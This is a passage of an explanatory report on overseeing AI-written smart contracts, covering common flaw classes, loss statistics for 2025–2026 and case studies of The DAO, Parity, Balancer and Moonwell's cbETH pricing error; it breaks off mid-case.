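# Overseeing AI-written smart contracts when errors cannot be undone

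## Smart contracts, their characteristic flaws and the forms of oversight

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs exactly as written when someone calls it. A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and transactions copied across many computers, which agree on new entries without a bank or other central party. Nick Szabo coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, and the blockchain Ethereum made the idea practical in 2015. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which hands over the product once the buyer has put in enough money and needs no shopkeeper. Smart contracts now run currency exchanges and lending markets, and together they hold billions of dollars of users' money (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*).

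Developers increasingly get AI models to write this code. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (Do, Sohrabi and Hassan, 2026) describes a workflow in which a developer explains the contract in ordinary language, the model returns a program, and the developer tests, compiles and deploys it. The paper says that many developers stop after one generation if the code passes basic functional tests. Such tests show that the contract works when used as intended, but they show very little about whether an attacker could drain its funds.

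### How a contract runs

Most contracts on Ethereum and the blockchains modeled on it are written in Solidity, a programming language made for smart contracts. A compiler turns the Solidity into bytecode, the elementary instructions that the network's computers execute. Deploying a contract means placing it on a live blockchain, after which nobody can normally edit its code. Deployment is an ordinary transaction except that it carries compiled code and names no recipient, according to *Deploying smart contracts*, another of Ethereum's guides. The new contract gets an address and can then hold a balance, as a person's account can.

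A user calls the contract by sending a transaction that specifies the contract's address, the function to run, the inputs and any money to transfer. The network processes transactions one at a time, and every computer on it reaches the same result from the same starting point. No employee reviews the request. A contract can also call other contracts within the same transaction. Lending markets look up prices on exchanges this way, and several of the flaws below depend on such calls.

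Everything a contract uses is open to view. Solidity lets a programmer mark a variable "private", but anyone with a copy of the ledger can still read its value, which is the first pitfall listed in Solidity's *Security Considerations*. The bytecode is always public, but the readable Solidity is public only if the developers publish it, and many do not. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programs run by MATS and the AI company Anthropic, looked at recently deployed tokens on the Binance Smart Chain, a large blockchain. Of the 39,000 that people had traded in September 2025, about 23,500 had verified source code. An attacker can also copy the blockchain's current state to a private machine and rehearse there without risk until an attack works.

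### What "irreversible" means

Once the network has accepted a transfer into the ledger, no bank or help desk can cancel it, even if the transfer was a theft. Developers also cannot fix a bug in deployed code with an ordinary software update unless they designed the contract to allow one, according to *Smart Contracts*, an overview from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The main exceptions to these limits are upgradeable contracts, emergency pauses and intervention by the people who operate the chain.

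A transaction can still be undone before it settles. If a condition in the code fails partway through and the program aborts, the network discards everything the transaction did, including payments it had already made. A check that the programmer wrote in advance can therefore stop a theft completely, but noticing the same problem after the transaction settles recovers nothing.

Irreversible errors can cause losses even when nobody steals anything. In 2017, a flaw in digital wallets from the company Parity locked up more than $300 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. *Smart contract security*, Ethereum's main guide to the subject, lists the money as locked forever.

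### Four classes of flaw

Reentrancy is a flaw in which a contract hands control to an outside party before updating its own records, so the outside party can repeat an action before the records change. It can happen because sending money to a contract also runs that contract's code.

A contract might hold a pool of 10 coins, of which one depositor owns 1 and other people own 9. Its withdrawal function reads the depositor's record, pays out that amount, and then sets the record to zero. This works when the money goes to a person's ordinary account. But the depositor may be another contract, programmed to request another withdrawal whenever money arrives. The pool then pays 1 coin and receives the new request before it has set the record to zero. The record still shows 1, so the pool pays again.

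| | Pool pays first, then clears the record | Pool clears the record first, then pays |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Record reads 1; pool pays 1 and has 9 left | Record reads 1; pool sets it to 0, pays 1 and has 9 left |
| Second request, made during the first | Record still reads 1; pool pays 1 and has 8 left | Record reads 0; the pool owes nothing |
| Tenth request | Record still reads 1; pool pays its last coin | Record reads 0; the pool owes nothing |
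| Result | The depositor has 10 coins, 9 of them other people's | The depositor has 1 coin and the pool keeps 9 |

The right-hand column shows the full fix, which programmers call checks-effects-interactions. The contract checks the request, updates its records, and only then interacts with anyone outside. A second defense is a lock that refuses new requests until the current one has finished.

In 2016 a thief used reentrancy to take 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contract. In a reentrancy attack, the attacker sends a contract a second request before it has recorded the first. Yet in July 2025 the trading platform GMX lost $42 million to a reentrancy flaw introduced by an unaudited patch in 2022, according to *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026), part of a catalog of weaknesses from the software security nonprofit OWASP. One reason the flaw survives is that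 the second request can arrive through a different function, or through another contract that relies on the same records, and then no single function looks wrong when a reviewer reads it alone.

An access-control flaw is a missing or wrong check on who may call a sensitive function. Anyone can call a function marked public, so a function that creates new tokens or pays out the contract's earnings has to check who is calling it. Xiao and colleagues found a live contract that collected trading fees on behalf of people who had launched tokens. If the launcher had not named a beneficiary, the contract accepted any address the caller supplied, so a stranger could collect the fees. A check can also test the wrong thing. Solidity's documentation gives the example of a wallet that checks who started the chain of calls instead of who is making the current one. If the owner sends a payment to a malicious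 contract, that contract can then call the wallet, and the wallet will accept the call because the owner started the chain.

A price oracle supplies a contract with the price of an asset, and errors in this class come from relying on a price that somebody can manipulate. Suppose a lending contract lends up to 75 percent of the value of a borrower's collateral and takes its prices from one small exchange. A token normally trades there at $1. An attacker buys enough of it to push the price to $4, then deposits 1,000 tokens as collateral. The contract values them at $4,000 and lends $3,000. The attacker keeps the loan and abandons collateral worth about $1,000. Attackers do not need to be wealthy, because flash loans let anyone borrow a very large sum if they repay it within the same transaction. The remedies in OWASP's *SCWE-112* include ignoring exchanges with too little trading, combining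 several price feeds or averaging prices over time, and rejecting any price too far from a reference.

A business-logic flaw is code that runs as written but does not do what the protocol's designers intended. (A protocol here is the whole financial service that a set of contracts provides.) OWASP's *SC02:2026 Business Logic Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of a lending contract that is supposed to limit loans to 75 percent of the borrower's collateral. The function instead ignores the collateral and compares the amount requested with 75 percent of that same amount. With the ratio set at 75 percent, it refuses every loan, and at 100 percent or above it would grant every loan. OWASP's commentary calls the check a tautology, which is right only for the higher setting, so even a few lines written to teach the flaw are easy to misread. The mistake can be much smaller. Xiao and colleagues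 describe how an attacker took more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer in November 2025 by exploiting the direction in which its code rounded numbers.

Flaws in this class are hard for any reviewer, human or machine, to find. A program can search for payments made before the records are updated, but it can't discover that way that a fraction should round in the pool's favor, because only the designers know that, or at best it is written in their documents. The boundary of the class is also unclear. A lending contract that relies on a thinly traded price is also running its rules exactly as written, so it could be placed in either class.

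### Where oversight can act

There are eight points in a contract's life at which somebody can catch an error or limit its damage.

1. In the specification, developers state precisely what the code must and must not do, including its invariants, which are properties that must hold after every possible action, such as balances adding up to the total supply.
2. During generation, whoever directs the writing, by a person or a model, can insist on simple code and on existing libraries that others have already tested heavily.
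3. In testing and static analysis, developers run the code on chosen and random inputs, and use tools that inspect it automatically for known flaw patterns without running it.
4. In an audit, outside experts review one codebase for a limited time and end with a report of the flaws they found.
5. Formal verification is mathematical proof that the code satisfies a written specification in every case the proof covers.
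6. With staged deployment, the team opens the contract to small sums first and raises the limit as it gains confidence.
7. Monitoring means watching the live contract for suspicious events, such as a withdrawal above a set size.
8. Emergency response is a plan, prepared in advance, for who does what once an attack or a serious flaw comes to light.

Monitoring and emergency response begin only once the contract holds money, and they are of little use unless the design allows somebody to intervene. The earlier points of oversight depend on one another. A test can catch an error only if its writer thought of the case, and an auditor without a specification must guess the intention from the same code that contains the error. Ethereum's guide warns developers not to treat audits as a "silver bullet". It also recommends bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report a flaw instead of exploiting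 it.

Code review misses some dangers altogether. A compiler bug can turn flawless Solidity into faulty bytecode, and an attacker who steals the owner's keys can use the owner's powers over a contract that has no bugs. *Smart contract security guidelines*, a checklist on Ethereum's site, tells developers to plan for stolen keys. Do and colleagues point out that attackers can run the same static-analysis tools as developers, and can ask an AI model to look for flaws in any contract they find. Developers therefore have little excuse for skipping the cheapest forms of review, since somebody will find any flaw that those tools catch easily.

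### Misses and false alarms

Most of the evidence on reviewers, human or AI, counts the real flaws they find and the false alarms they raise. Suppose a contract contains 10 serious bugs, meaning flaws that the auditors or study would rate critical, high or medium. A reviewer submits 12 reports, and 8 of them describe real bugs. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of known flaws that the reviewer found, which here is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The other 4 reports are false alarms. A second reviewer submits 100 reports, 9 of them correct, which gives a higher detection rate of 90 percent but leaves the developers 91 false alarms to work through. Current benchmarks for AI agents would rank the second reviewer higher because, as Peng and colleagues caution about their own benchmark and others, they measure only recall and do not penalize false alarms.

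The word "known" matters as well. A bug that nobody has found is missing from the list, and so it lowers no one's score.

A reviewer with a high detection rate can still leave a contract open to attack, because an attacker needs only one missed bug. If a reviewer has a 95 percent chance of catching any given bug, and the chances are independent, the probability of catching all 10 bugs in a contract is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. At 99 percent per bug, it is about 90 percent. Adding reviewers helps less than it would if their misses were independent, since a bug that is subtle for one reviewer is often subtle for the next.

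For much ordinary software that would be tolerable. A company that finds a hole in its website can patch it overnight, restore its database from a backup and ask the bank to reverse payments, so the damage depends largely on how long the hole stayed open. A smart contract can lose its entire balance in one transaction. If review of 100 contracts holding $10 million each misses a bug in just one, and a thief exploits it, users lose $10 million despite the review's 99% success rate. A false alarm takes some hours of an expert's time. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, unless there are so many that the people checking them stop doing it properly.

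Xiao and colleagues compared past exploits and found no meaningful correlation between any of their measures of complexity and what an exploit earned. Earnings depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time. Solidity's documentation recommends restricting how much a contract can hold. Such a limit, if it works, caps the loss even from a bug that every reviewer missed.

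## Records of losses: which flaws cost the most

Blockchains are public, so anyone can see a large theft, and several companies publish running totals of losses. But their totals for the same year differ by hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of the money was lost for reasons unrelated to contract code, such as stolen keys. To find out which flaws in code cost the most, we first need to know what each company counts.

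### How the collections are compiled

TRM Labs and Chainalysis, two companies that trace cryptocurrency for police forces, banks and exchanges, publish regular totals for cryptocurrency crime. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) adds the dollar value of funds stolen in hacks to the value of transfers into addresses that the company has tied to criminals. The company treats the result as a minimum and expects to revise it upward, because investigators often link an address to a crime long after the event.

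TRM counted $2.87 billion stolen in nearly 150 hacks in 2025. Chainalysis counted $3.41 billion from January to early December, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). Thefts from individuals probably explain part of the gap, because Chainalysis tracks break-ins to personal wallets. Fortune (2025) reports 158,000 of these, far more than TRM's count could include. Francis (2026), in *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026*, gives a lower total for 2025, $2.51 billion.

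OWASP covers only smart contract failures. Its 2026 ranking draws on 122 incidents from 2025, with losses of $905.4 million, according to *OWASP 2026 Rankings Are Out*, a forum post by BlockEden.xyz. Those losses are a little under a third of TRM's total for the year, although OWASP and TRM probably used different lists of incidents.

One theft distorts all the totals for 2025. In February the exchange Bybit lost $1.46 billion, which was 51 percent of TRM's total and roughly 40 percent of Chainalysis'. The three largest hacks made up 69 percent of Chainalysis' total, and the largest were 1,000 times the size of the median hack, according to figures in Asia Times. Without Bybit, TRM's total is $1.41 billion, and OWASP's $905.4 million in contract losses would be nearly two thirds of it. So faulty contracts cost more than everything else in 2025 only if the count excludes Bybit.

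### Stolen keys and faulty code

Every account on a blockchain has a private key, a secret number that authorizes its transactions. Anyone who obtains the key can spend the money, because the network processes a thief's transactions the same way as the owner's. TRM uses the term "infrastructure compromise" for key thefts and attacks on the systems that store and use keys. These attacks cost more than contract exploits in 2025, according to *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, the company's summary of its annual report.

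TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) reports 207 hacks and $972 million in losses in the first half of 2026. Contract exploits made up 125 of the hacks, but infrastructure compromises accounted for about 76 percent of the losses and only about 15 percent of the incidents.

TRM gives no dollar total for contract exploits, but its percentages imply a maximum. Infrastructure compromises took about $739 million, leaving about $233 million for everything else, including $24 million that robbers took by physically coercing a victim. The 125 contract exploits therefore cost at most about $209 million, or an average of at most $1.7 million each, while the 31 or so infrastructure compromises averaged about $24 million. Contract exploits made up 60 percent of the incidents and at most 22 percent of the losses.

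However, the 76 percent depends heavily on two thefts in April 2026, when thieves whom TRM links to North Korea took about $285 million from Drift and $292 million from KelpDAO. Without those two thefts, infrastructure compromises account for about $162 million of the remaining $395 million, or 41 percent.

Drift and KelpDAO are both decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols, which provide financial services through smart contracts. A collection that sorts losses by type of victim would put both under DeFi, and a reader could easily mistake the $577 million for the cost of bad contract code. TRM sorts by method and attributes the losses to attacks on credentials and signing systems. The term "access control" causes similar confusion. OWASP uses it for a contract that fails to check who is calling a function, whereas TRM's summary lists "access control planes" among the infrastructure that attackers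 target. An auditor reading the contract could catch the missing check but could do little about an administrator's stolen password beyond pointing out how much damage its holder could do.

TRM counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 in the first half of 2025 and more than the nearly 150 in all of 2025. TRM attributes the rise to the growing number of protocols and tokens that can be attacked. Better detection may account for some of it, since the company also reports faster and more complete tracing. Most of the additional hacks were small contract exploits. The median hack cost $219,000, while the mean was $4.7 million.

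Code flaws can still cause large losses. In September 2026 attackers used a software bug in the Liquid Network, a network for moving bitcoin, to exchange worthless tokens for $320 million in bitcoin, according to Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026). The 125 contract exploits in TRM's half-year cannot have cost that much combined. A collection limited to smart contracts might leave out the Liquid bug because it was in the network's own software, but it was still a code error that a reviewer could in principle have found.

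### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) gives a slightly higher estimate and ranks the theft as the largest in cryptocurrency history. The FBI attributes it to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies involvement.

*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarizes the account Binance published on November 3. In June, an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the device, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the team. In September, they contacted another engineer with a fake job offer. During the second interview, they told the engineer to download an assignment containing malicious code, which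 gave them access to Binance's systems. By October 20, they were using the engineer's device to take over two more.

On October 29 the attackers reached the tools that control Binance's wallets. They used stolen credentials to make an internal signing service send almost $400 million. They took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin while staff were investigating the first alert, and about 50 more transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion.

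Chainalysis reconstructed the theft from the public ledger and found that the attackers used a smart contract of their own on Ethereum. They submitted valid signed authorizations that let a Binance wallet run the contract's code, then called the wallet to empty it. Other Binance wallets appear to have sent money by ordinary signed transfers. Neither Binance nor Chainalysis describes a flaw in any of the exchange's contracts, so an audit of that code would have had nothing to find.

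Neither *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) nor Binance's own account attributes the theft to faulty code written by a model. According to the article, an employee who wanted an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement in June and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that engineers use to install other software. Binance also lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques the attackers later used to move through its systems. The article's full headline blames employees' "vibe coding", which means letting a model write software from loose instructions, but the article itself does not describe this as the cause.

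A single theft of this size makes a yearly total almost useless for judging contract security. Francis puts 2026 losses at $8.74 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure. *Hackers Stole a Record $9.2 Billion of Crypto This Year* (Daodu, 2026) gives a total $460 million higher, although the two articles appeared within days of each other.

| Total | Amount | Largest theft | Amount without it |
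|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, 2025 | $2.87 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | $1.41 billion |
| TRM Labs, first half of 2026 | $972 million | KelpDAO, $292 million | $680 million |
| Francis, 2026 to about the start of November | $8.74 billion | Binance, $6.34 billion | $2.40 billion |
| Daodu, 2026 to about the end of October | $9.2 billion | Binance, $6.34 billion | $2.86 billion |

The reported tripling comes entirely from Binance's loss of control over its wallets. Without that loss, Francis's total for the first ten months of 2026 would be slightly below the total for all of 2025.

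### Contract flaws by rank and by cost

OWASP's Smart Contract Top 10 ranks the flaws in contract code itself. The list below gives the 2026 order, as the audit firm Zealynx reproduces it, and briefly explains each class.

| Rank | Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access control | The contract fails to check who may call a sensitive function |
| 2 | Business logic | The code runs as written but defeats the designers' intention |
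| 3 | Price oracle manipulation | The contract trusts a price that an attacker can move |
| 4 | Flash loan attacks | An attacker enlarges another flaw with money borrowed for one transaction |
| 5 | Lack of input validation | The contract accepts values that it should refuse |
| 6 | Unchecked external calls | The contract calls another one and ignores a failure |
| 7 | Arithmetic errors | The contract rounds wrongly or loses precision |
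| 8 | Reentrancy | The contract hands over control before updating its records |
| 9 | Integer overflow and underflow | A number passes its limit and wraps around to a wrong value |
| 10 | Proxies and upgrades | The mechanism for replacing a contract's code is itself faulty |

The security company CredShields led the analysis behind the OWASP list and weighted incidents by their impact, according to a press release from CyberNewswire (2026). OWASP also adjusts the order for what it expects in the coming year, so the list is partly a forecast. A high rank therefore does not mean that a class of flaw had the most incidents or caused the largest losses. Some of the firms that help to make or promote the list also sell audits.

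Public dollar figures suggest a different order. Business-logic flaws rank second, but they cost about $63.8 million in 2025, according to BlockEden.xyz, or 7 percent of the $905.4 million. Reentrancy ranks eighth, yet the $42 million theft from GMX alone was two thirds of what business-logic flaws cost that year. A single large theft can move a class several places in a ranking by dollars, so one year's ranking is a poor guide to the next.

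The figures also depend on how flaws are classified. The rounding error that cost Balancer more than $120 million in 2025 is a business-logic flaw in the sense used here. But OWASP has a separate class for arithmetic errors, and its business-logic class totals only $63.8 million in losses, so it cannot include the Balancer theft. If Balancer is among the 122 incidents, counting it as business logic would raise that class's share of losses from 7 percent to about 20 percent.

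Flash loans make the classes even harder to separate, because they do harm only in combination with another flaw. If an attacker uses one to distort a price that a lending contract relies on, the theft fits three of the top four classes. TRM reports that attackers increasingly combine several manipulations in one exploit. Anyone who assigns each incident to a single class has to decide which flaw mattered most, and two careful analysts could easily disagree.

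Access control flaws most clearly belong near the top. OWASP ranks them first, and they keep causing losses in very different kinds of contracts. The rank of price oracle flaws is less certain, because some of the losses they cause may be recorded under flash loans or business logic. Reentrancy no longer seems to be among the most frequent causes of loss, but it can still drain a large protocol's funds.

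Loss records also contain only flaws that attackers exploited, so they omit bugs that reviewers caught before deployment. Suppose developers write 100 reentrancy flaws and 20 business-logic flaws in a year. Reviewers catch 98 of the reentrancy flaws and 10 of the business-logic flaws, and attackers exploit the rest. The records will contain two reentrancy thefts and ten business-logic thefts, even though developers wrote five times as many reentrancy flaws.

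BlockEden.xyz's post argues that the new ranking is a reason to rethink how auditors work, and Zealynx recommends testing invariants and proving the most valuable properties instead of checking code for one class of flaw at a time. That may well be good advice for business logic, where searching for known patterns does little. But reentrancy may rank low because auditors and automatic tools always look for it, and it could climb again if they stopped. So the ranking is better evidence of where current review fails than of which checks developers can drop.

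### Audited, old and unpublished contracts

It is hard to establish whether audited contracts lose less money than unaudited ones. TRM advises organizations to keep paying for audits because code exploits are the most common kind of attack, but its half-year figures do not separate exploited contracts that had passed an audit from those that had not.

Even a collection of losses that separated audited contracts from unaudited ones could mislead. Projects that pay for audits tend to hold more money, so they attract more thieves and lose more in each failure. Suppose 1,000 audited contracts hold $10 million each and 9,000 unaudited contracts hold $100,000 each. In one year, thieves empty 10 of the audited contracts and 180 of the unaudited ones.

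| | Audited | Unaudited |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Thefts | 10 | 180 |
| Share of all thefts | 5% | 95% |
| Money lost | $100 million | $18 million |
| Share of all losses | 85% | 15% |
| Chance of theft per contract | 1% | 2% |

In the table, audited contracts make up only 5 percent of the victims but 85 percent of the money lost, so an audit firm and a critic of audits could each cite a true figure. Only the last row compares risks, and calculating it requires the number of audited contracts that were not robbed, which a list of thefts does not include. Even then, the difference between 1 and 2 percent might not be due to audits, because a team that pays for an audit may also hire better programmers and test more.

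The label "audited" is also imprecise, because an audit covers only one version of the code. The reentrancy flaw at GMX entered through a patch that nobody had audited. A collection that marks whole projects as audited can count such a theft as a failure of review, even though no reviewer had seen the faulty lines.

Unpublished code is a little easier to study, because anyone can check whether a contract's source is public. In June 2026 Chainalysis linked $36.7 million in losses to contracts whose developers had never published their source. The losses came from four incidents, the largest being $26.2 million at Truebit. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* lists the other three: $5.9 million at Trusted Volumes, through an access-control flaw; $3.2 million at Aperture Finance, where the attacker bypassed an input check; and $1.4 million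 at Ekubo, where a contract failed to verify who was calling it back.

Keeping the source private did not protect these contracts, because attackers can work from the bytecode. Publishing the source makes it easier for honest outsiders to find and report flaws. The $36.7 million in losses does not show whether unpublished contracts are riskier than published ones, because calculating a loss rate requires knowing how much money such contracts hold in total. One failure, Truebit, also accounts for 71 percent of the losses.

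Truebit's contract was old as well as unpublished. A researcher quoted in Rekt's *Truebit* estimated that its developers had deployed it about five years before the theft, and observed that attackers were turning to old contracts more often. The flaw was an integer overflow, which ranks ninth on OWASP's list. DL News notes that developers and auditors now check new contracts rigorously for overflows. These checks can't fix code already on a blockchain, so an old contract keeps the mistakes that were common when its developers wrote it. Some developers suspect that attackers now use AI to search for such contracts.

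Truebit is a warning against trusting a contract just because it has held money for five years without a theft. Such a contract has only withstood the methods attackers had at the time. Some attacks on old code have a simpler explanation, though, which is that attackers have had longer to find its flaws. Thefts from old contracts cannot settle whether old code is more dangerous than new code without the ages of the contracts that survived.

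The age of exploited code also limits what loss records can show about AI. Truebit's developers deployed their contract before AI models could write such programs reliably, and the flaw at GMX dates from 2022, three years before anyone exploited it. Age is sometimes the only clue to whether AI wrote a contract, because OWASP and TRM classify incidents by how the attack worked, not by who or what wrote the code. Developers may not know which lines came from a model, and after a theft they have little reason to disclose what they do know.

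If delays like these are common, many of the thefts of 2025 and 2026 came from mistakes people made years earlier. In that case, flaws in the contracts that models write today may not appear in the loss figures until around 2030, and a year with few recorded thefts from AI-written contracts would be weak evidence that those contracts are safe. Stronger attackers may shorten the delay, but for now researchers have to measure the quality of AI-written code directly or infer it from individual failures in code whose authorship is documented.

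## Case reports: how reviewed code failed, with and without AI authors

The code, its edit history and the auditors' reports are often public, so investigators can sometimes tell who wrote a faulty line and who read it before deployment. People wrote the code that failed at The DAO, Parity and Balancer. At the lending protocol Moonwell, the edit history lists an AI model as co-author of part of the change that introduced the error. All four projects' code had undergone some form of review.

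### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund with no manager. In the spring of 2016 people paid in about 12 million ether and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. Anyone who disagreed with the majority could leave through a "split", which moved their share of the ether into a new fund.

The split function was open to reentrancy because it sent out the departing member's share and a reward payment before setting the member's token balance to zero.

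Slock.it, whose programmers wrote The DAO's code, had hired Déjà vu Security to review it. Outsiders came close to catching the flaw in time. On June 9, 2016, the programmer Peter Vessenes published a warning about this type of flaw, and within days people had found it in the part of the code that handled rewards. Slock.it prepared a fix for that part and announced on June 12 that no funds were at risk. The theft began five days later. It took 3.6 million ether, worth at least $50 million at the time, though a rewrite of Ethereum's ledger later returned the money.

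Testing the code with a hostile contract as the payment's recipient would have exposed the flaw, as would searching the whole codebase for the pattern once somebody had found it in one place. Static-analysis tools now do that search with little effort, but Solidity developers had almost none of these tools in early 2016.

### The Parity wallets

A multi-signature wallet is a contract that holds money for several owners and makes large payments only when enough of them approve. Parity Technologies, a maker of Ethereum software, offered one that many startups used. To make each new wallet cheap to deploy, its developers moved most of the code into a single shared contract, called a library. Each wallet held its own money and list of owners, and used the library's code for nearly everything else.

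One of the library's functions recorded who owned a wallet, and a new wallet was supposed to run it once, at the start. But anyone could call the function, and it did not check whether the wallet already had owners, so a stranger could take over an existing wallet. In July 2017 a thief did this to three wallets and took about 153,000 ether, worth about $30 million.

Parity deployed a corrected library the next day. Its set-up function could not run on a wallet that already had owners, which protected the customers' wallets. But the library was itself a contract, and nobody had set it up, so on November 6 a user was able to become its owner and then called a function that deletes the contract. The 587 wallets that depended on the library could no longer make payments, and the 513,774 ether in them, worth about $150 million at that day's price, has been stuck ever since. The figure of more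 than $300 million in Ethereum's guide probably reflects an early overestimate or a later price.

Parity's post-mortems describe uneven review. Developers from the Ethereum Foundation, Parity and elsewhere had examined the original wallet, but Parity then restructured the code, and the new version did not get the same scrutiny. In August 2017, about three months before the loss, an outside contributor recommended running the set-up function on the library itself. This would have prevented the loss, but Parity mistook the suggestion for a convenience and left it for a later update.

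An auditor could have caught the July flaw by listing every public function and asking who should be allowed to call it. The November flaw was harder to see in the source because the code was safe in any contract that somebody had already set up. One deployed contract had no owner, and checking the live system for contracts without owners would have revealed the flaw.

### Balancer

Balancer is an exchange that holds tokens in pools and sets prices by formula. Verichains' *Balancer Exploit* explains that the pools that failed on November 3, 2025, let people trade assets whose values stay close together. These might be different dollar-backed coins, or ether and tokens that represent staked ether (ether that owners lock up to help run the network and earn rewards).

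Different tokens use different units, so the contract first converts every amount to a common scale of 18 decimal places, according to Boorghani's *Balancer V2 Exploit Explained*. It then calculates a trade that keeps D, an overall measure of the pool, as constant as possible. A customer can fix either the amount to pay in or the amount to take out. If the customer fixes the amount to take out, the contract calculates the payment and should round so that the customer pays very slightly too much.

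According to Rekt's *Balancer*, the conversion function always rounded down. Suppose a customer asks for 9 of a token's smallest units and the conversion multiplies by 1.1. The contract rounds the result from 9.9 down to 9, so the customer pays 9 percent too little. On a request for billions of units, the same rounding would cost the pool less than one unit, which is why the flaw looked harmless. The developers had noticed it, and Rekt quotes their comment in the code that the error's effect was "expected to be minimal". The effect became significant once a pool held very little of a token. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) traces how the lost precision then distorted D, and with it the price of the pool's shares.

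Balancer had paid for far more review than The DAO or Parity. The audit firm OpenZeppelin had examined its code (Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues, writing for the firm, 2025), as had Trail of Bits, another audit firm (*Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*, 2025). Certora, a formal verification company, had proved some of the code's properties.

| Reviewer | What it examined | Why the flaw survived |
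|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin | Earlier versions of the code | Developers introduced the flaw afterward |
| Trail of Bits, 2021 | Linear Pools, another type of Balancer pool | The auditors reported the rounding but could not tell whether it was exploitable |
| Certora, 2022 | Proofs that the pools stayed solvent | The proofs did not cover the direction of rounding |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | Composable Stable Pools, the type that failed | The agreed scope left out the Stable Math library |

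Accounts of the case in the last row disagree about where the flaw was. BlockEden.xyz (2026) places it in the excluded library, but Rekt places it in the conversion function, which prepares the numbers for the library's formulas. If Rekt is right, the auditors may have reviewed the faulty line without the formulas that made it dangerous.

Trail of Bits writes that the attackers used "the same vulnerability that we reported in our audit" of 2021. Most studies of reviewers would count that as a detection, but the auditors then failed to judge how much harm a tiny error could do. They recommended extensive fuzz testing, in which a program runs the code on huge numbers of random inputs, to confirm that every operation rounded in the intended direction. But Trail of Bits concedes that a fuzz test might show a loss of one unit and still leave a developer unconcerned, because an attacker can profit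 from the loss only in a pool with unusual settings and little money in it. BlockEden.xyz says that the industry did not regard rounding as a major risk in 2021.

A stated invariant would have helped more than another general review. Certora (2025) describes applying one to Balancer's next version, requiring that a customer who swaps one token for another and back never ends up with more than they started with. Even a tiny gain breaks this rule, so nobody has to guess whether it matters. Certora proved the rule on a simplified pool and acknowledges that it does not rule out every exploit.

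Published losses range from a little over $120 million to about $130 million. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* attributes $113 million to Balancer and the rest to two exchanges built on copies of its code, Bex ($12.4 million) and Beets ($3.8 million). Balancer's preliminary report of November 5 confirmed the rounding error, according to AMBCrypto. AMBCrypto also gives a "total loss" of $257 million, but that figure is the fall in deposits, so it must include money that worried customers withdrew. Rescuers and freezes later recovered part of the stolen funds.

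### Moonwell before 2026

The Balancer theft caused trouble within a day at Moonwell, which lends tokens against collateral, mostly on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. The theft disrupted the market for wrsETH, a token that represents staked ether and that Moonwell accepted as collateral. On November 4, 2025, a price feed from Chainlink, a company that supplies prices to contracts, wrongly valued one wrsETH at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. Within 30 seconds, somebody was borrowing against that price. Moonwell was left with $3.7 million of bad debt, which is loans that nobody will repay and no collateral covers.

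Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, notes that Moonwell had followed the usual advice by taking prices from Chainlink instead of calculating its own. But Moonwell relied on Chainlink alone and had no limit to reject an impossible price. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that a smaller pricing failure on October 10 had already cost Moonwell $1.7 million. None of these accounts attributes either loss to AI.

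### The cbETH error

On February 15, 2026, Moonwell put into effect proposal MIP-X43, which connected its remaining markets to new Chainlink contracts that let Moonwell keep some of the profit others make from its price updates. Each asset needed a setting that named its price feed, and the setting for one asset was wrong.

The asset was cbETH, the exchange Coinbase's token for staked ether. Staking rewards accumulate inside it, so one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get a price in dollars, a contract has to multiply two numbers:

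dollar price of cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether) ≈ 1.12 × $1,964 ≈ $2,200

The setting should have named a composite oracle, which multiplies the price of cbETH in ether by the price of ether in dollars. BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the setting named only the feed for the first price, 1.12. Moonwell's contracts treated that number as a price in dollars, which undervalued cbETH by a factor of nearly 2,000, the missing dollar price of ether. This could happen even if every line of the program ran correctly.

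Lending contracts let anyone repay a borrower's debt and take the collateral once it is worth too little to cover the loan. This process, called liquidation, normally protects the lenders. Bots monitor loans for chances to liquidate. The table uses an invented borrower who owes $10,000 and has put up 10 cbETH. It leaves out the small bonus that liquidators usually earn.

| | At the correct price | At the reported price |
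|---|---|---|
| Value of one cbETH | $2,200 | $1.12 |
| Value of the collateral | $22,000 | $11.20 |
| Can a stranger liquidate the loan? | No | Yes |
| Cost of taking all the collateral | Not for sale | About $11 |
| Debt left without collateral | None | About $9,989 |

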